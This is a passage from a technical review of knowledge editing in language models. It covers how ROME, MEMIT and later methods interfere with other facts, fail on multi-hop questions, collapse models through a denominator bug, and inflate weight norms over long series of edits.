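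MEMIT also fits each layer differently from ROME. ROME requires the matrix to return exactly v*, while MEMIT minimizes the total error over the old keys and all the new ones, so it can leave a small error in one new fact if that reduces the error elsewhere. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) shows that both methods have the same goal, preserving old outputs while storing new ones, and differ in whether the new outputs must be exact.

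Meng and colleagues compared the methods on 10,000 false facts in GPT-J. The table gives the share of prompts on which the model preferred the desired answer to its alternative:

| | Edited fact | Rephrased | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 15.2% | 17.7% | 83.5% |
| ROME, one edit after another | 50.2% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| MEMIT, all at once | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% |

ROME worked well up to 10 edits and began to degrade at 32. After 10,000 edits it scored about 50%, the same as choosing between the two answers at random, so almost nothing usable was left. MEMIT stored nearly all the new facts but lost about ten points on the neighbouring ones, and about eleven in GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters.

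MEMIT does less well when edits arrive over time, as they would in a system that has to stay current. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes a long series of separate MEMIT edits to GPT-J, drawn from a sample of 2,000 facts. The score on neighbouring facts fell continuously, as it had with ROME, but the gradual decline lasted much longer with MEMIT before the model failed.

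### More facts than directions

An edit would not interfere with other subjects if every overlap were zero. Without C, this requires all the keys to be at right angles to each other. But a three-dimensional space has room for only three such directions, and a fourth must overlap with at least one of them. A network that has to represent more things than it has dimensions can use directions that are nearly at right angles and tolerate some overlap. Researchers call this superposition and first studied it in small artificial networks.

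Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, connected superposition to editing. They applied the ROME update n times in a row and worked out the total change for an original fact with key k_j:

total change = Σ p(k_i, k_j) × δ_i, summed over the edits i = 1 to n

Here p is the overlap from the formula above, and δ_i is the change that edit i makes to its own subject's value. An edited fact is also subject to interference, but only from later edits. If Ana's move is the first of 100 edits, the other 99 can disturb it.

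The overlap also has a geometric meaning. Multiplying every key by C^(−1/2), called whitening, removes the correlations between the keys' components. The overlap is then the dot product of the two whitened keys, divided by the squared length of the edited one. In the example, whitening widens the angle between Ana's key and Ben's from 53 to 79 degrees. Interference disappears only at 90 degrees. Because of the division, the overlap depends on which fact is edited. An edit to Ana passes 12% of its change to Ben, while an edit to Ben would pass 28% to Ana.

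Hu and colleagues then measured the overlaps between 128 facts in 11 models, from the smallest GPT-2 to the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2. They found some overlap in every layer of every model. Most overlaps were very close to zero, but a few were far larger than a normal distribution would produce. An edit should therefore leave most facts almost untouched but strongly disturb a few.

The most extreme overlaps can be explained more simply by how the names end than by shared knowledge. In the first layer of GPT-J, 14 of the 16,256 overlaps were 1.00, and the next highest was 0.13. In every pair with an overlap of 1.00, the two names end alike. Hu and colleagues read each key at the last token of the name, and GPT-J's first feed-forward module receives only that token, with no information from earlier words. Two names with the same last token therefore have identical keys there, even if the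 facts about them are unrelated. Hu and colleagues interpret these pairs as closely related facts, such as the native languages of Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky, but one of the pairs is Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1. The shared last token doesn't explain the overlaps in deeper layers, where editors normally work and where Hu and colleagues found more superposition.

Overlap seemed to decrease as models grew. Within the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 families, larger models tended to have higher kurtosis, a statistic that rises when most values sit close to the average and a few lie far away. Hu and colleagues take high kurtosis as a sign of weak superposition, but it's an indirect sign, because halving every overlap in a model would halve the interference without changing the kurtosis. Size isn't the only influence, since the Llama-2 models had lower kurtosis than some smaller models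 from the other two families.

The paper's main conclusion is that superposition is the fundamental reason models fail after many edits. The formula for the edited layer is sound, and in a test, GPT-J's confidence in unrelated facts did fall as ROME edits accumulated, but this doesn't establish that superposition alone was responsible. Hu and colleagues also expect the interference to grow in proportion to the number of edits, but the overlaps they measured average about zero, so some of the changes should cancel. If the changes were independent, 100 edits would typically cause about 10 times the interference of one.

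Later work supports the narrower claim that overlap determines which other facts an edit damages. Baser and colleagues compared the internal vectors of pairs of facts before an edit, and found that their similarity closely tracked how much editing one fact disturbed the other. This held across five editing methods and three models of up to 8 billion parameters. One of the five methods, AlphaEdit, tries to confine its update to directions that existing keys don't use. The trend that Hu and colleagues report stops at 13 billion parameters, so it is still unknown whether much larger models have enough room to keep their keys from overlapping.

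## When the consequences of an edit do not follow

Besides interfering with other facts, an edit can fail to make the changes it implies. For example, a model edited to move Ana from Sydney to San Francisco may still give Sydney time for her. It may have learned her time zone as a separate fact. ROME's search for a new value doesn't involve that fact, so the old time zone may survive. Or the model may work out the time zone by first finding Ana's city and then finding the time zone there. The edit should then change the time zone too, but only if the new city is available before the layers that hold facts about San Francisco.

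### Questions that need several facts

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested edited models on questions that require combining two to four facts, or hops. One question asks where the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters. The original answer is Emeryville, because Andrew Stanton created WALL-E and works for Pixar, which is based there. Two edits make James Watt the film's creator and move the University of Glasgow to Beijing. Watt worked for the university, so the right answer is now Beijing.

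They used only chains in which GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, could recall every unedited fact. They wrote three versions of each question and counted a case as correct if the model answered any of them correctly. They also tried chain-of-thought prompting, which shows the model worked examples so that it writes out its reasoning before answering. The table gives the results for 3,000 cases. MEND, the third editor, trains a second network to turn ordinary fine-tuning updates into narrower ones.

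| GPT-J | Recalls the edited facts | Recalls the whole chain | Answers the question | Answers with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | – | 100% | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| MEND | 73.2% | 60.4% | 8.0% | 11.7% |
| ROME | 88.3% | 84.6% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.2% | 91.3% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

Before the edits, GPT-J could recall every fact but still missed most of the questions that combined them. The edits removed most of its limited ability to combine facts. After MEMIT, for 91.3% of the chains, it could recall every fact when asked about them one at a time, but it correctly answered only 7.0% of the questions that combined them. The results were similar for real events between 2021 and 2023, such as a new British prime minister. ROME stored every edit, yet the model correctly answered only 0.3% of the questions without written reasoning.

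The edited models did worse on longer chains. With written reasoning, ROME scored 37.3% on two-hop questions, close to the unedited model's 39.5%, but only 10.0% on three hops and 7.7% on four. The unedited model did best on four hops, at 52.4%, so the longer questions weren't harder in themselves. But they also involved more edits, averaging about 3.1 for four hops and 1.5 for two. ROME's score fell from 23.7% on questions with one edit to 5.0% on those with four, so the number of edits may explain some of the decline.

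### Where the chain breaks

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, looked for the cause inside GPT-J. They built on an earlier finding that models tend to work out the first fact of a chain in early layers and use the second in later ones. If that is right, the best layer for an edit should depend on the fact's place in the chain.

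One of their questions asks which country the tallest building in the world is in. An edit to the first fact makes the Eiffel Tower the tallest building, so the answer becomes France. An edit to the second fact moves the Burj Khalifa to Spain, so the answer becomes Spain. He and colleagues made such edits with ROME at different layers and prompted the model to answer directly, without writing out its reasoning. The table gives its accuracy on the two-hop questions:

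| Layer edited | Edit to the first fact | Edit to the second fact |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 22.5% | 6.7% |
| 15 | 14.2% | 8.9% |
| 20 | 3.3% | 10.0% |
| Six layers from 5 to 20 | 23.3% | 39.8% |

The question about the tallest building doesn't contain the words "Burj Khalifa", so the model has to identify the building before it can use the edit. By then, the computation may have passed layer 5. Moving the edit to layer 20 raised accuracy on these questions from 3.9% to 10.0%, but edits at that depth were much worse in general. When He and colleagues asked about the edited second fact directly but in new words, accuracy was 79.7% with the edit at layer 5 and 28.1% with it at layer 20. They link this drop to the keys, which differ more between two wordings of a prompt in deeper layers.

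Nobody can know whether a future question will use a fact first or second, so no single layer is right for every question. Copying the edit into six layers roughly doubled average accuracy, from 16.1% to 31.6%, with all the gain coming from edits to the second fact. But in a separate test of neighbouring facts, the share of prompts on which the model still preferred the right answer fell from 76.3% to 17.0%, and its writing became repetitive.

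An edited model may also repeat the edited answer when the question calls for a different one. It may say "Eiffel Tower" instead of "France", for example, because the edit has made that name so likely. When He and colleagues removed the intermediate answer from the model's output, the number of correct answers after a layer-5 edit rose from 85 to 121, while for the unedited model it rose only from 121 to 125. They also found that in 46% of cases the original answer was still among the ten most likely tokens after the edit, so the model could still use the old fact.

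*Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) reports that some components in the middle and later layers of GPT-2 Large contribute to multi-hop recall but stay inactive when the model recalls a single fact. A search for the components behind single-fact recall would therefore miss them. The paper also describes CaKE, a method that generates multi-hop questions from an edit and fine-tunes the model to answer them using the new fact. All of this evidence comes from small, old models, and larger ones may store facts differently.

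### Six tests of an edit's consequences

RippleEdits, a benchmark that Cohen and colleagues published in the same year as MQuAKE, covers more kinds of consequence, but its test questions reach at most two steps from the edit. Cohen and colleagues took 2,000 recently added facts from Wikidata, 1,000 random facts and 1,000 about popular subjects, which add up to 4,000, although the abstract gives a total of 5,000. They used the recent facts as edits and turned the others into edits by swapping in a false object of the same type, such as naming London as the capital of France. They also wrote rules by hand for 54 relations, specifying which other relations depend on each one and how to find the new answer. A program used these rules to produce about 19 to 27 test questions per edit.

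The questions fall under six criteria, which Cohen and colleagues illustrate with the edit to Prince's siblings, which adds Nicholas Carminowe:

| Criterion | What should be true after the edit | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Carminowe's sibling is Prince | Implied change |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's | Implied change |
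| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Carminowe | Implied change |
| Subject aliasing | Prince Roger Nelson has the same new sibling | Implied change |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling | Interference |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same as before | Interference |

Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that the model could repeat, and only test questions for which it had known the relevant facts beforehand. Even so, the weight-editing methods averaged between 38% and 66% across the six criteria. Scores varied widely by criterion. They never fell below 86.8% on subject aliasing, but ROME on GPT-2 scored 26.5% on logical generalization and about 38% on each kind of compositionality. Scores were especially low for popular subjects, which have more connections to other facts. On GPT-J, ROME scored 53.8% on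 logical generalization for random facts but 5.5% for facts about popular subjects.

Relation specificity scores are also low, at 37.6% for ROME on GPT-2. These scores cover other facts about the edited subject, which share its key in the ROME formula. Edits disturbed facts about other subjects much less in the tests by Meng and colleagues, although those tests only compared the probabilities of two answers. The preservation scores are less informative because there was only about one preservation question for every two edits. MEMIT on GPT-2, for example, scored 100% on two groups of facts and 20% on the third.

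A model that fails these tests may not be reasoning from the old fact. Cohen and colleagues read 200 of ROME's failures on each of three models and found that 20% to 27% repeated the original answer. In the rest, the model either declined to answer, for example by calling the answer "a mystery", or produced a wrong name or unrelated text.

### The same tests on diffusion models

In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) ran part of RippleEdits on masked diffusion models, a newer kind of language model. These models start with an answer that is all blanks and fill it in over several steps, instead of writing from left to right. They adapted MEMIT to two such models, LLaDA (8 billion parameters) and Dream (7 billion), and compared them with ordinary models of the same size.

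Edits with short answers worked well on both kinds of model, but longer answers were a problem for the diffusion models. On LLaDA, the success rate fell from 92% for one-token answers to 27% for four-token answers, while on LLaMA-3 it fell from 98% to 89%. Park and Jo traced much of the difference to how MEMIT chooses the new value. Their version optimized that value only for a blank answer. If the answer is "Inter Miami", the model may predict both words correctly at the start, but no longer predict "Miami" once it has filled in "Inter". Including partly filled answers in the optimization raised LLaDA's success rate on four-token answers to 73%.

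They then made 100 single edits about popular subjects from RippleEdits:

| | Edits that took | Logical generalization | Compositionality I | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 | 44% | 19% | 45% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5 | 99% | 6% | 39% | 41% |
| LLaDA | 18% | 33% | 67% | 65% |
| LLaDA, corrected | 58% | 14% | 83% | 73% |
| Dream | 20% | 50% | 50% | 56% |
| Dream, corrected | 70% | 22% | 70% | 51% |

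The results can't rank the two kinds of model, although the diffusion models scored higher on consequences. Each row averages only the edits that took, so the rows cover different sets of between 18 and 99 edits. Scores for logical generalization were lower with the correction, but it also let the models store more edits, including harder ones. On the edits that took both with and without it, only nine for LLaDA and eight for Dream, the scores were identical. The Qwen2.5 row is the easiest to interpret because nearly every edit took. Its 6% for logical generalization suggests that the problem from 2023 remains in a more recent model.

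### Putting the new fact in the prompt

Cohen and colleagues also tested a method that leaves the weights unchanged. They put the new fact at the start of the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", and then asked the test question. On the random facts, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model averaged 82.5% with this method, compared with 48.7% with ROME. GPT-3, whose weights they couldn't edit, averaged between 78% and 90% on the three groups. Since the model reads the new fact as text, every layer can use it, and the stored facts about other subjects don't change. But the edit works only while the new fact is in the prompt.

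A system with thousands of edits can't put all of them in every prompt, so it has to find the relevant ones. Zhong and colleagues built MeLLo to do this. It breaks a question into smaller ones, has the model answer each, and searches a store of edits for anything that contradicts the answer. With GPT-3.5, it answered 52.1% of MQuAKE's questions correctly when the store held the edits for one case, but 30.9% when it held those for 3,000. The main difficulty was finding the edits. With the larger store, MeLLo found all the edits a question needed only 59.7% of the time, and when it did, the model answered 73.1% of the questions correctly.

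Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *RIPPLECOT*, added worked examples to the prompt. Each has a new fact, a question, a line of reasoning and an answer. In one, the new fact is that the actress Ellie Kemper is a citizen of Croatia, and the question asks for the head of state of her country. The reasoning goes from Kemper to Croatia and from Croatia to Zoran Milanović. The model sees five such examples before the real question, so it can copy the method as well as read the new fact. The table compares RippleCoT with simpler prompts and ROME:

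| | ROME | "Imagine that" | "Think step by step" | RippleCoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MQuAKE | 18.1% | 67.2% | 59.3% | 81.7% |
| Vicuna-7B, MQuAKE | 12.2% | 20.6% | 20.0% | 87.3% |
| GPT-J, RippleEdits | 48.4% | 26.1% | 30.2% | 47.5% |
| Vicuna-7B, RippleEdits | 68.7% | 82.0% | 43.2% | 89.8% |

Telling these small models to think step by step worked less well than showing them how, and it lowered the score in three of the four rows. But the MQuAKE results probably overstate how well RippleCoT works, because Zhao and colleagues took their examples from MQuAKE, so the model had already seen that style of question. On RippleEdits, RippleCoT was no better than ROME for GPT-J.

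More recent evidence still supports keeping edits outside the weights. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) compared weight editing with a simple system that retrieves new facts as text. The retrieval system outperformed every weight-editing method in all the conditions they tested, which covered different kinds of knowledge, different numbers of edits, and reasoning models.

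### How much reasoning can repair

Written reasoning can help even when the edit is in the weights. On MQuAKE's real-world changes, it raised MEND's score from 16.0% to 38.2%, compared with 46.8% for the unedited model. The layer experiments suggest that it helps because, once the model has written "Burj Khalifa", the name is part of its input. The next step starts again from the first layer, so an edit at layer 5 is no longer too early. *EngramEdit* (2026) gives a similar explanation for its own method, which changes stored vectors that the model activates when a fact comes up. In tests on 3,000 MQuAKE cases, each written step could activate the updated vectors it needed, and the method kept its advantage over other editors on questions of up to four hops.

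MQuAKE makes this easier than it would be in practice, because its questions spell out which facts to combine. For example, a question about the capital of the country where someone's spouse holds citizenship specifies what to look up and in what order. But "Can Ana take a call at nine?" doesn't mention her home city, so the model has to infer that her move matters. The logical generalization questions in RippleEdits are closer to the question about Ana, and GPT-3 scored 31% to 69% on them, compared with 83% to 100% on compositionality I. Some of the gap may reflect caution, since GPT-3 declined to answer 49% of a sample of the logical generalization questions.

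A correct answer doesn't prove that the model reasoned from the edit. *PokeMQA* (2023) therefore introduced a stricter score for MQuAKE that gives credit only if every intermediate answer is also correct.

This matters more for models trained to reason at length before they answer. *CRANE* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested edits on reasoning models that also take images. The standard test feeds the model the desired answer piece by piece and checks whether it predicts each next piece, so the model never reasons. The edits looked almost perfect on this test. Huang and colleagues then let the model reason freely and used another language model to judge whether its answer was right and rested on the edited fact. For one model, Vision-R1, scores were 5.5 to 99 percentage points lower than on the standard test, depending on the editing method and the image.

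One edit labeled a photo of the UNAM Central Library in Mexico City as Brasenose College, Oxford, but the model recognized the library and rejected the edit in its reasoning. Huang and colleagues supplied edits through the prompt and tested them with a different photo of the subject. Vision-R1 succeeded 57.2% of the time when the image was compatible with the edit, but only 10.8% when it wasn't. Fine-tuning the weights instead left the model unable to produce its reasoning in the required format.

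These results show that longer reasoning can work against an edit, but they don't show that a model will always go back to its old memories. The photo was good evidence that the edit was false, while a text-only model with an outdated memory of Ana's address has no comparable evidence against an edit. Huang and colleagues also trained a model to follow a retrieved edit even when the image contradicts it, and it did so in 96.9% of such cases. The same training would presumably make it easier to get the model to accept a false edit.

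## How edits can destabilise a whole model

A model that misses an implied change, such as Ana's new time zone, is inconsistent about some facts but still works. Collapse is much worse, because the model loses its general language ability and can't write a sensible sentence about anything.

Locality, one of the usual tests of an edit, checks only a few unrelated questions, so it can miss a model's collapse or make a small error look like one. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples from GPT-2 XL. One edit made Microsoft the manufacturer of Motion, an Apple product. It got a perfect locality score, yet the model could no longer predict ordinary text and scored 55% on a test of physical common sense where guessing gives 50%. The other edit moved Vanderbilt University from Nashville to Toronto. It scored zero on locality, but the model did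 as well on the common-sense test as before.

### Collapse from a single edit

Running a full set of benchmarks after every edit would take too long, so Yang and colleagues used perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text that people have written:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(token i | earlier tokens) )

N is the number of tokens in the text, and p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. If the model gives each of these tokens a probability of 1/50, its perplexity is 50, as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens each time. To check the measure, they made 23 edited versions of each of three models, with perplexities from normal to about 50,000. Scores on general tasks fell as perplexity rose. They counted a perplexity above 1,000 as a collapse.

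They then made thousands of single edits, each to a fresh copy of the model. With ROME and CounterFact, a standard set of 21,919 false facts, a single edit caused a collapse in 77 cases for GPT-2 XL, 85 for GPT-J and 21 for Llama-2 7B. Earlier studies may have missed these collapses because they occurred in fewer than four cases in a thousand, and those studies tested a sample of edits or reported averages. The table shows the worst case for each model. In PIQA, the model chooses the better of two ways to do a physical task. In HellaSwag, it chooses the best of four endings to a passage, and in LAMBADA, it predicts a passage's last word.

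| | Perplexity | PIQA | HellaSwag | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 68 | 70.8% | 40.0% | 44.6% |
| GPT-2 XL, one edit | 179,838 | 52.7% | 25.7% | 0% |
| GPT-J, unedited | 50 | 75.4% | 49.5% | 61.4% |
| GPT-J, one edit | 184,391 | 51.9% | 26.2% | 0% |
| Llama-2 7B, unedited | 37 | 78.5% | 57.1% | 68.1% |
| Llama-2 7B, one edit | 7,751 | 50.9% | 26.1% | 0.1% |
| Random guessing | – | 50% | 25% | 0% |

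GPT-J chooses from about 50,000 tokens, so a model that gave them all the same probability would have a perplexity of about 50,000. The edited GPT-J did worse than that, which means it often gave a high probability to the wrong token.

Even a true edit can destabilise a model. When Yang and colleagues used ROME to teach GPT-J that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter, the model began to produce meaningless text. In the harmful edits to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the subject was usually a single common word at the very start of the prompt, such as "Canada" or "Minecraft". An edit to the prompt "Ana lives in" would also be at risk if the model treats "Ana" as one token. In Llama-2, the harmful edits involved names that end in a full stop, such as "Clint Murchison, Jr."

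### A denominator close to zero

In *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), the same group found the cause. The denominator of ROME's update was tiny in the harmful cases, averaging 0.04 for GPT-2 XL, compared with 9.60 for ordinary edits. For GPT-J, the averages were 0.04 and 12.78.

The number was tiny because of an inconsistency in ROME's code. In theory, the denominator uses the subject's averaged key twice. The code used that key, k̄, once and then k_u, the key of the bare subject with no text in front of it:

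denominator = (C⁻¹k̄)ᵀ k_u

The two keys are usually so similar that the substitution does no harm, but they differ sharply when the subject is the first token of the prompt. That token has no earlier tokens to draw on, so its internal vector looks unlike any other. The product of two such different keys can be close to zero.

This affects the whole model because the same denominator sets every other subject's share of the edit. Suppose the denominator should be 9.60 but comes out as 0.04, 240 times smaller. A subject that would have received 1% of the change now receives 240%. Thousands of unrelated keys have small overlaps of this kind, so one edit can disrupt all of them.

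Yang and colleagues tested the role of the first token in several ways. When they put random text in front of the harmful prompts, the keys looked normal again. The effect was also absent from T5's encoder, where the first token can draw on later ones. Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral normally avoid the problem because their input starts with a special marker, so the subject never comes first. Without the marker, they collapsed too. The Llama-2 cases with full stops also had tiny denominators. Yang and colleagues don't know why, and the same edits did no harm to four other models.

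Benz and colleagues tested the explanation on three new edits to GPT-2 XL:

| Edit | Subject's position | Subject's length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sri Lanka is south of Australia | Start of prompt | Several tokens | Perplexity almost unchanged |
| The capital of Germany is Paris | Middle of prompt | One token | Perplexity normal |
| China is in Antarctica | Start of prompt | One token | Perplexity 50 times higher |

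All three facts are absurd, but only the last edit had a one-token subject at the start of the prompt. For that edit, the denominator and the size of the update both differed from their normal values by a factor of about a thousand. These are single examples, chosen to illustrate a tool, but the results match what the explanation predicts.

The fix is to use the averaged key throughout. On the harmful edits to GPT-2 XL, this lowered the highest perplexity from 26,085 to 71, close to the unedited model's 69. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) independently proposed a similar fix. When Benz and colleagues applied it to the China edit, all their measurements returned to normal.

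However, the repaired edits often didn't work. In the cases that had caused collapse, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer only 5% of the time, GPT-J 31% and Llama-2 19%. The edit was now stored under the averaged key, but a prompt that begins with the subject still produces the unusual first-token key, which doesn't retrieve the new value. Putting random text before the prompt raised the success rates to 100%, 100% and 91%, but rephrased questions still succeeded only 17% to 33% of the time. The fix therefore prevents the collapse but leaves the edit weak when a prompt starts with the subject.

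The inconsistency also affects how to read older results. *Rebuilding ROME* calls edits that cause a sudden collapse "disabling edits", and notes that they do so whenever they occur in a series. About one in 260 edits to GPT-J using randomly chosen CounterFact facts is disabling. Meng and colleagues made 10,000 ROME edits to GPT-J in one test, which probably included dozens of disabling edits. But the model had begun to degrade after 32 edits, so there must also be a slower kind of damage.

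### How the weights grow

In a separate experiment, Yang and colleagues made 107 edits to Llama-2, one after another, leaving out the facts known to cause collapse. The model's perplexity barely changed with ROME, but rose from 37 to 100 with MEMIT, to about 2,200 with fine-tuning and to about 45,000 with MEND. A hundred edits is very few for a system that has to keep up with the news, and ROME and MEMIT have problems with longer series.

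The clearest sign of this trouble is that the edited weights keep growing. Researchers measure their size by the norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries in a matrix. *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) reports that the norm of the edited matrix in GPT-2 XL rose under all four methods tested, while the other matrices stayed the same and scores on general tasks fell. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026), 10,000 MEMIT edits raised the norm of one GPT-J layer from 105.5 to 20,946.7, nearly 200 times its original value.

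A simplified version of ROME, without the matrix C, shows where the growth comes from. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) analyses this version. Its update replaces the layer's output for one key and leaves the output for every key at right angles to it unchanged, so the squared norm changes by:

‖W_n‖² − ‖W_{n−1}‖² = (‖v_new‖² − ‖v_old‖²) / ‖k‖²

Here W_n is the matrix after n edits, k is the subject's key, v_old is what the layer returned for that key just before the edit, and v_new is what it returns afterwards. If the new value is longer than the old one, the weights grow. The old value is computed from the current weights, so larger weights tend to produce longer old values. If each new value is longer than the old one by about the same proportion, the growth compounds. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* predicts exponential growth on average and finds it in experiments.

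Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, give a less alarming upper limit. In their analysis, each edit by an editor that ignores earlier edits can increase the norm by at most a fixed amount, so the limit grows linearly. Unlike the previous result, theirs assumes that the change requested in each edit stays below a fixed size, and exponential growth in the values would eventually break that assumption.

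The analysis also explains why accounting for earlier edits helps. Some editors, including AlphaEdit, add the keys of past edits to the set that each new edit should leave alone. As that set grows, the permitted update shrinks, so that the nth update is roughly proportional to 1/n. The total therefore grows roughly like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., which is only logarithmic. After 10,000 edits this sum is about 9.8, compared with 10,000 if every update had size 1.

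### Why growth does harm

Because all the layers add to the same vector, a layer with very large weights can outweigh the others. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, call this "importance hacking". The model outputs the new fact because the edited layers now contribute more to every answer, including answers that depend on information from other layers. In Llama-3 8B, they found that the norm of the edited layers grew to more than ten times its original value with MEMIT and doubled with AlphaEdit.

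Edits that enlarge a model's weights don't always produce a larger signal in later layers. In *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges*, the internal vectors of GPT-2 XL became smaller after 2,000 ROME edits, and by layer 40 they were roughly half their original length. The larger weights still change what later layers receive, and those layers were trained on vectors of a different size.

Growth isn't the only cause of the damage. AlphaEdit causes far less growth than MEMIT, but models edited with it still degrade. Gupta and colleagues point to overfitting, which here means making the model much too sure of its new facts. An unedited Llama-3 8B gives the right answer to a factual prompt an average probability of 49%. After an edit, the probability of the new answer was 77% with MEMIT, 75% with AlphaEdit and 99% with EMMET, a version of ROME that handles several edits at once.

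They tested the idea by changing when the search for a new value stops. Normally it continues after the new answer has become the most likely one, raising its probability further. Their version stops as soon as the new answer ranks first in every context used for the search. The table shows scores for Llama-3 8B after 10,000 edits, made in batches of 100:

| | Edited fact | Rephrased | Neighbouring facts |
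|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 49.7% | 49.3% | 51.3% |
| MEMIT, early stop | 65.8% | 57.6% | 50.3% |
| AlphaEdit | 72.7% | 63.4% | 52.9% |
| AlphaEdit, early stop | 88.4% | 82.1% | 56.5% |

Stopping early made each edit weaker, but the models retained more of their edits at the end of the series and kept their general abilities for longer. Overly strong edits had evidently been damaging earlier ones.

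Gupta and colleagues then combined early stopping with a limit on the norm in ENCORE, and report making 10,000 edits to Llama-3 8B without a loss on six general tasks. This is good evidence that the two problems do harm, but it doesn't show that the model's other facts survived. A model that has lost many individual facts can still do well on general tasks such as judging the sentiment of a film review, and even the best score on neighbouring facts in the table is close to the 50% expected from guessing.

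### How many edits a model survives

The earliest edits in a series are the most likely to fail, as Hu and colleagues' superposition formula implies. *HiEdit* (2026) gives examples from Llama-3 8B after 2,000 to 20,000 edits. Models edited with other methods often gave wrong answers or broken text, especially when asked about an early edit. A model would therefore be more likely to give an outdated or garbled address for a user who moved house last year than for one who moved last week.

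Liu and colleagues compared making edits in sequence with making them all at once. After about 2,000 sequential edits with either MEMIT or AlphaEdit, Llama-3 8B lost the new facts and the ability to classify a sentence's sentiment. When all the edits were made in one batch, the model still worked after 10,000. The model can therefore hold that many new facts, so the damage must come largely from how sequential methods add them.

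One solution would be to go back to the original weights and redo every edit whenever a new one arrives, but this becomes slow and requires storing every edit. Liu and colleagues derived an update that gives the same result without starting again:

W_{j+1} = W_j + λ (v_{j+1} − W_j k_{j+1}) k_{j+1}ᵀ A_{j+1}⁻¹

This is a slightly rearranged form of the original equation. W_j is the matrix after j edits, k_{j+1} and v_{j+1} are the key and value of the next edit, and λ sets the weight of new facts relative to old ones. The matrix A is a running total of the original and edited keys, so the editor doesn't have to store each key separately. The bracket contains only the change still needed after all the earlier edits. In exact arithmetic, the result at every step is identical to a single batch edit, and the limit on the norm doesn't rise with the number of edits. On a real computer, small rounding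 errors can accumulate across edits.

Other methods store new facts in an added component and leave most or all of the original weights alone. *MEMOIR* (2025) compares several of them with AlphaEdit after 15,000 edits to Llama-3:

| | Reliability | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| WISE | 0.43 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| GRACE | 0.99 | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| MEMOIR | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.98 |

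The low scores reflect different failures. The model edited with WISE lost more than half of its new facts but answered unrelated questions as before, so it was still usable. The model edited with AlphaEdit lost its new facts and changed its answer to every unrelated question in the test, as one would expect from a collapsed model. GRACE kept nearly all its edits but often failed to apply them when a question was reworded.

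AlphaEdit's score of 0.02 here is hard to reconcile with its 72.7% in the test by Gupta and colleagues. The difference is probably partly due to scoring. Gupta and colleagues used the older measure, which counts an edit as successful if the new answer is more likely than the old one, so a ruined model can still score about 50%. Reliability normally requires the model to produce the new answer. The two tests also used different sets of facts. A claim that a method "survives 10,000 edits" therefore means little without the scoring rule, the batch size and a test of something other than the edits.

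*More Edits, More Stable* (2026) introduces StableEdit and tests it on up to 2 million edits. Over a series of 500,000 edits, it did better than its closest rival, UltraEdit, on three models. Several older editors scored close to zero on Mistral 7B after about 20,000 edits. These tests measure how well the model recalls its edits, but checking its general abilities is just as important. *BetaEdit* (2026) tests those abilities over 2,000 editing steps. As the total change to the weights grew, scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, declined until some of the models were completely corrupted.

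### Damage to shared structure

A model may also store related facts as parts of a larger pattern. In Llama-3.1 405B, for example, the internal vectors for the twelve months form a ring, with December next to January. Such a pattern lets a model work out facts it has never seen, but moving one point can distort the rest. Nishi and colleagues call this distortion "representation shattering" and studied it in the artificial world mentioned earlier, where 2,048 made-up entities are arranged in circles.

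The world has three circles. Each contains all the entities in its own random order, so an entity's neighbours in one circle can't be used to predict its neighbours in another. Each circle has eight relations, one for each distance from one to four places in each direction, for 24 in total. Nishi and colleagues wrote random walks through this world as strings of entities and relations, and trained a two-layer transformer to predict the next item.

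The model learned both the individual facts and the circles. It recalled 94% to 99% of the facts it had seen. It did equally well when it had seen a fact in only one direction and had to infer the other, for example that if B comes after A, then A comes before B. On new chains of two relations, it scored between 79% and 94%. In a plot of its internal vectors, the entities formed rings in the right order.

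To measure how much an edit distorts these rings, Nishi and colleagues compared the distances between all pairs of entities before and after:

R = ‖D_after − D_before‖ / ‖D_before‖

D is a table of the distances, and the bars again mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Take three entities at positions 0, 1 and 2 on a line, with distances of 1, 1 and 2. If an edit moves the last one to position 3, the distances become 1, 2 and 3. Two of them have changed by 1, so R = √(2/6), or about 0.58. One limitation is that R would be 1 if every distance doubled, even though the pattern had kept its shape.

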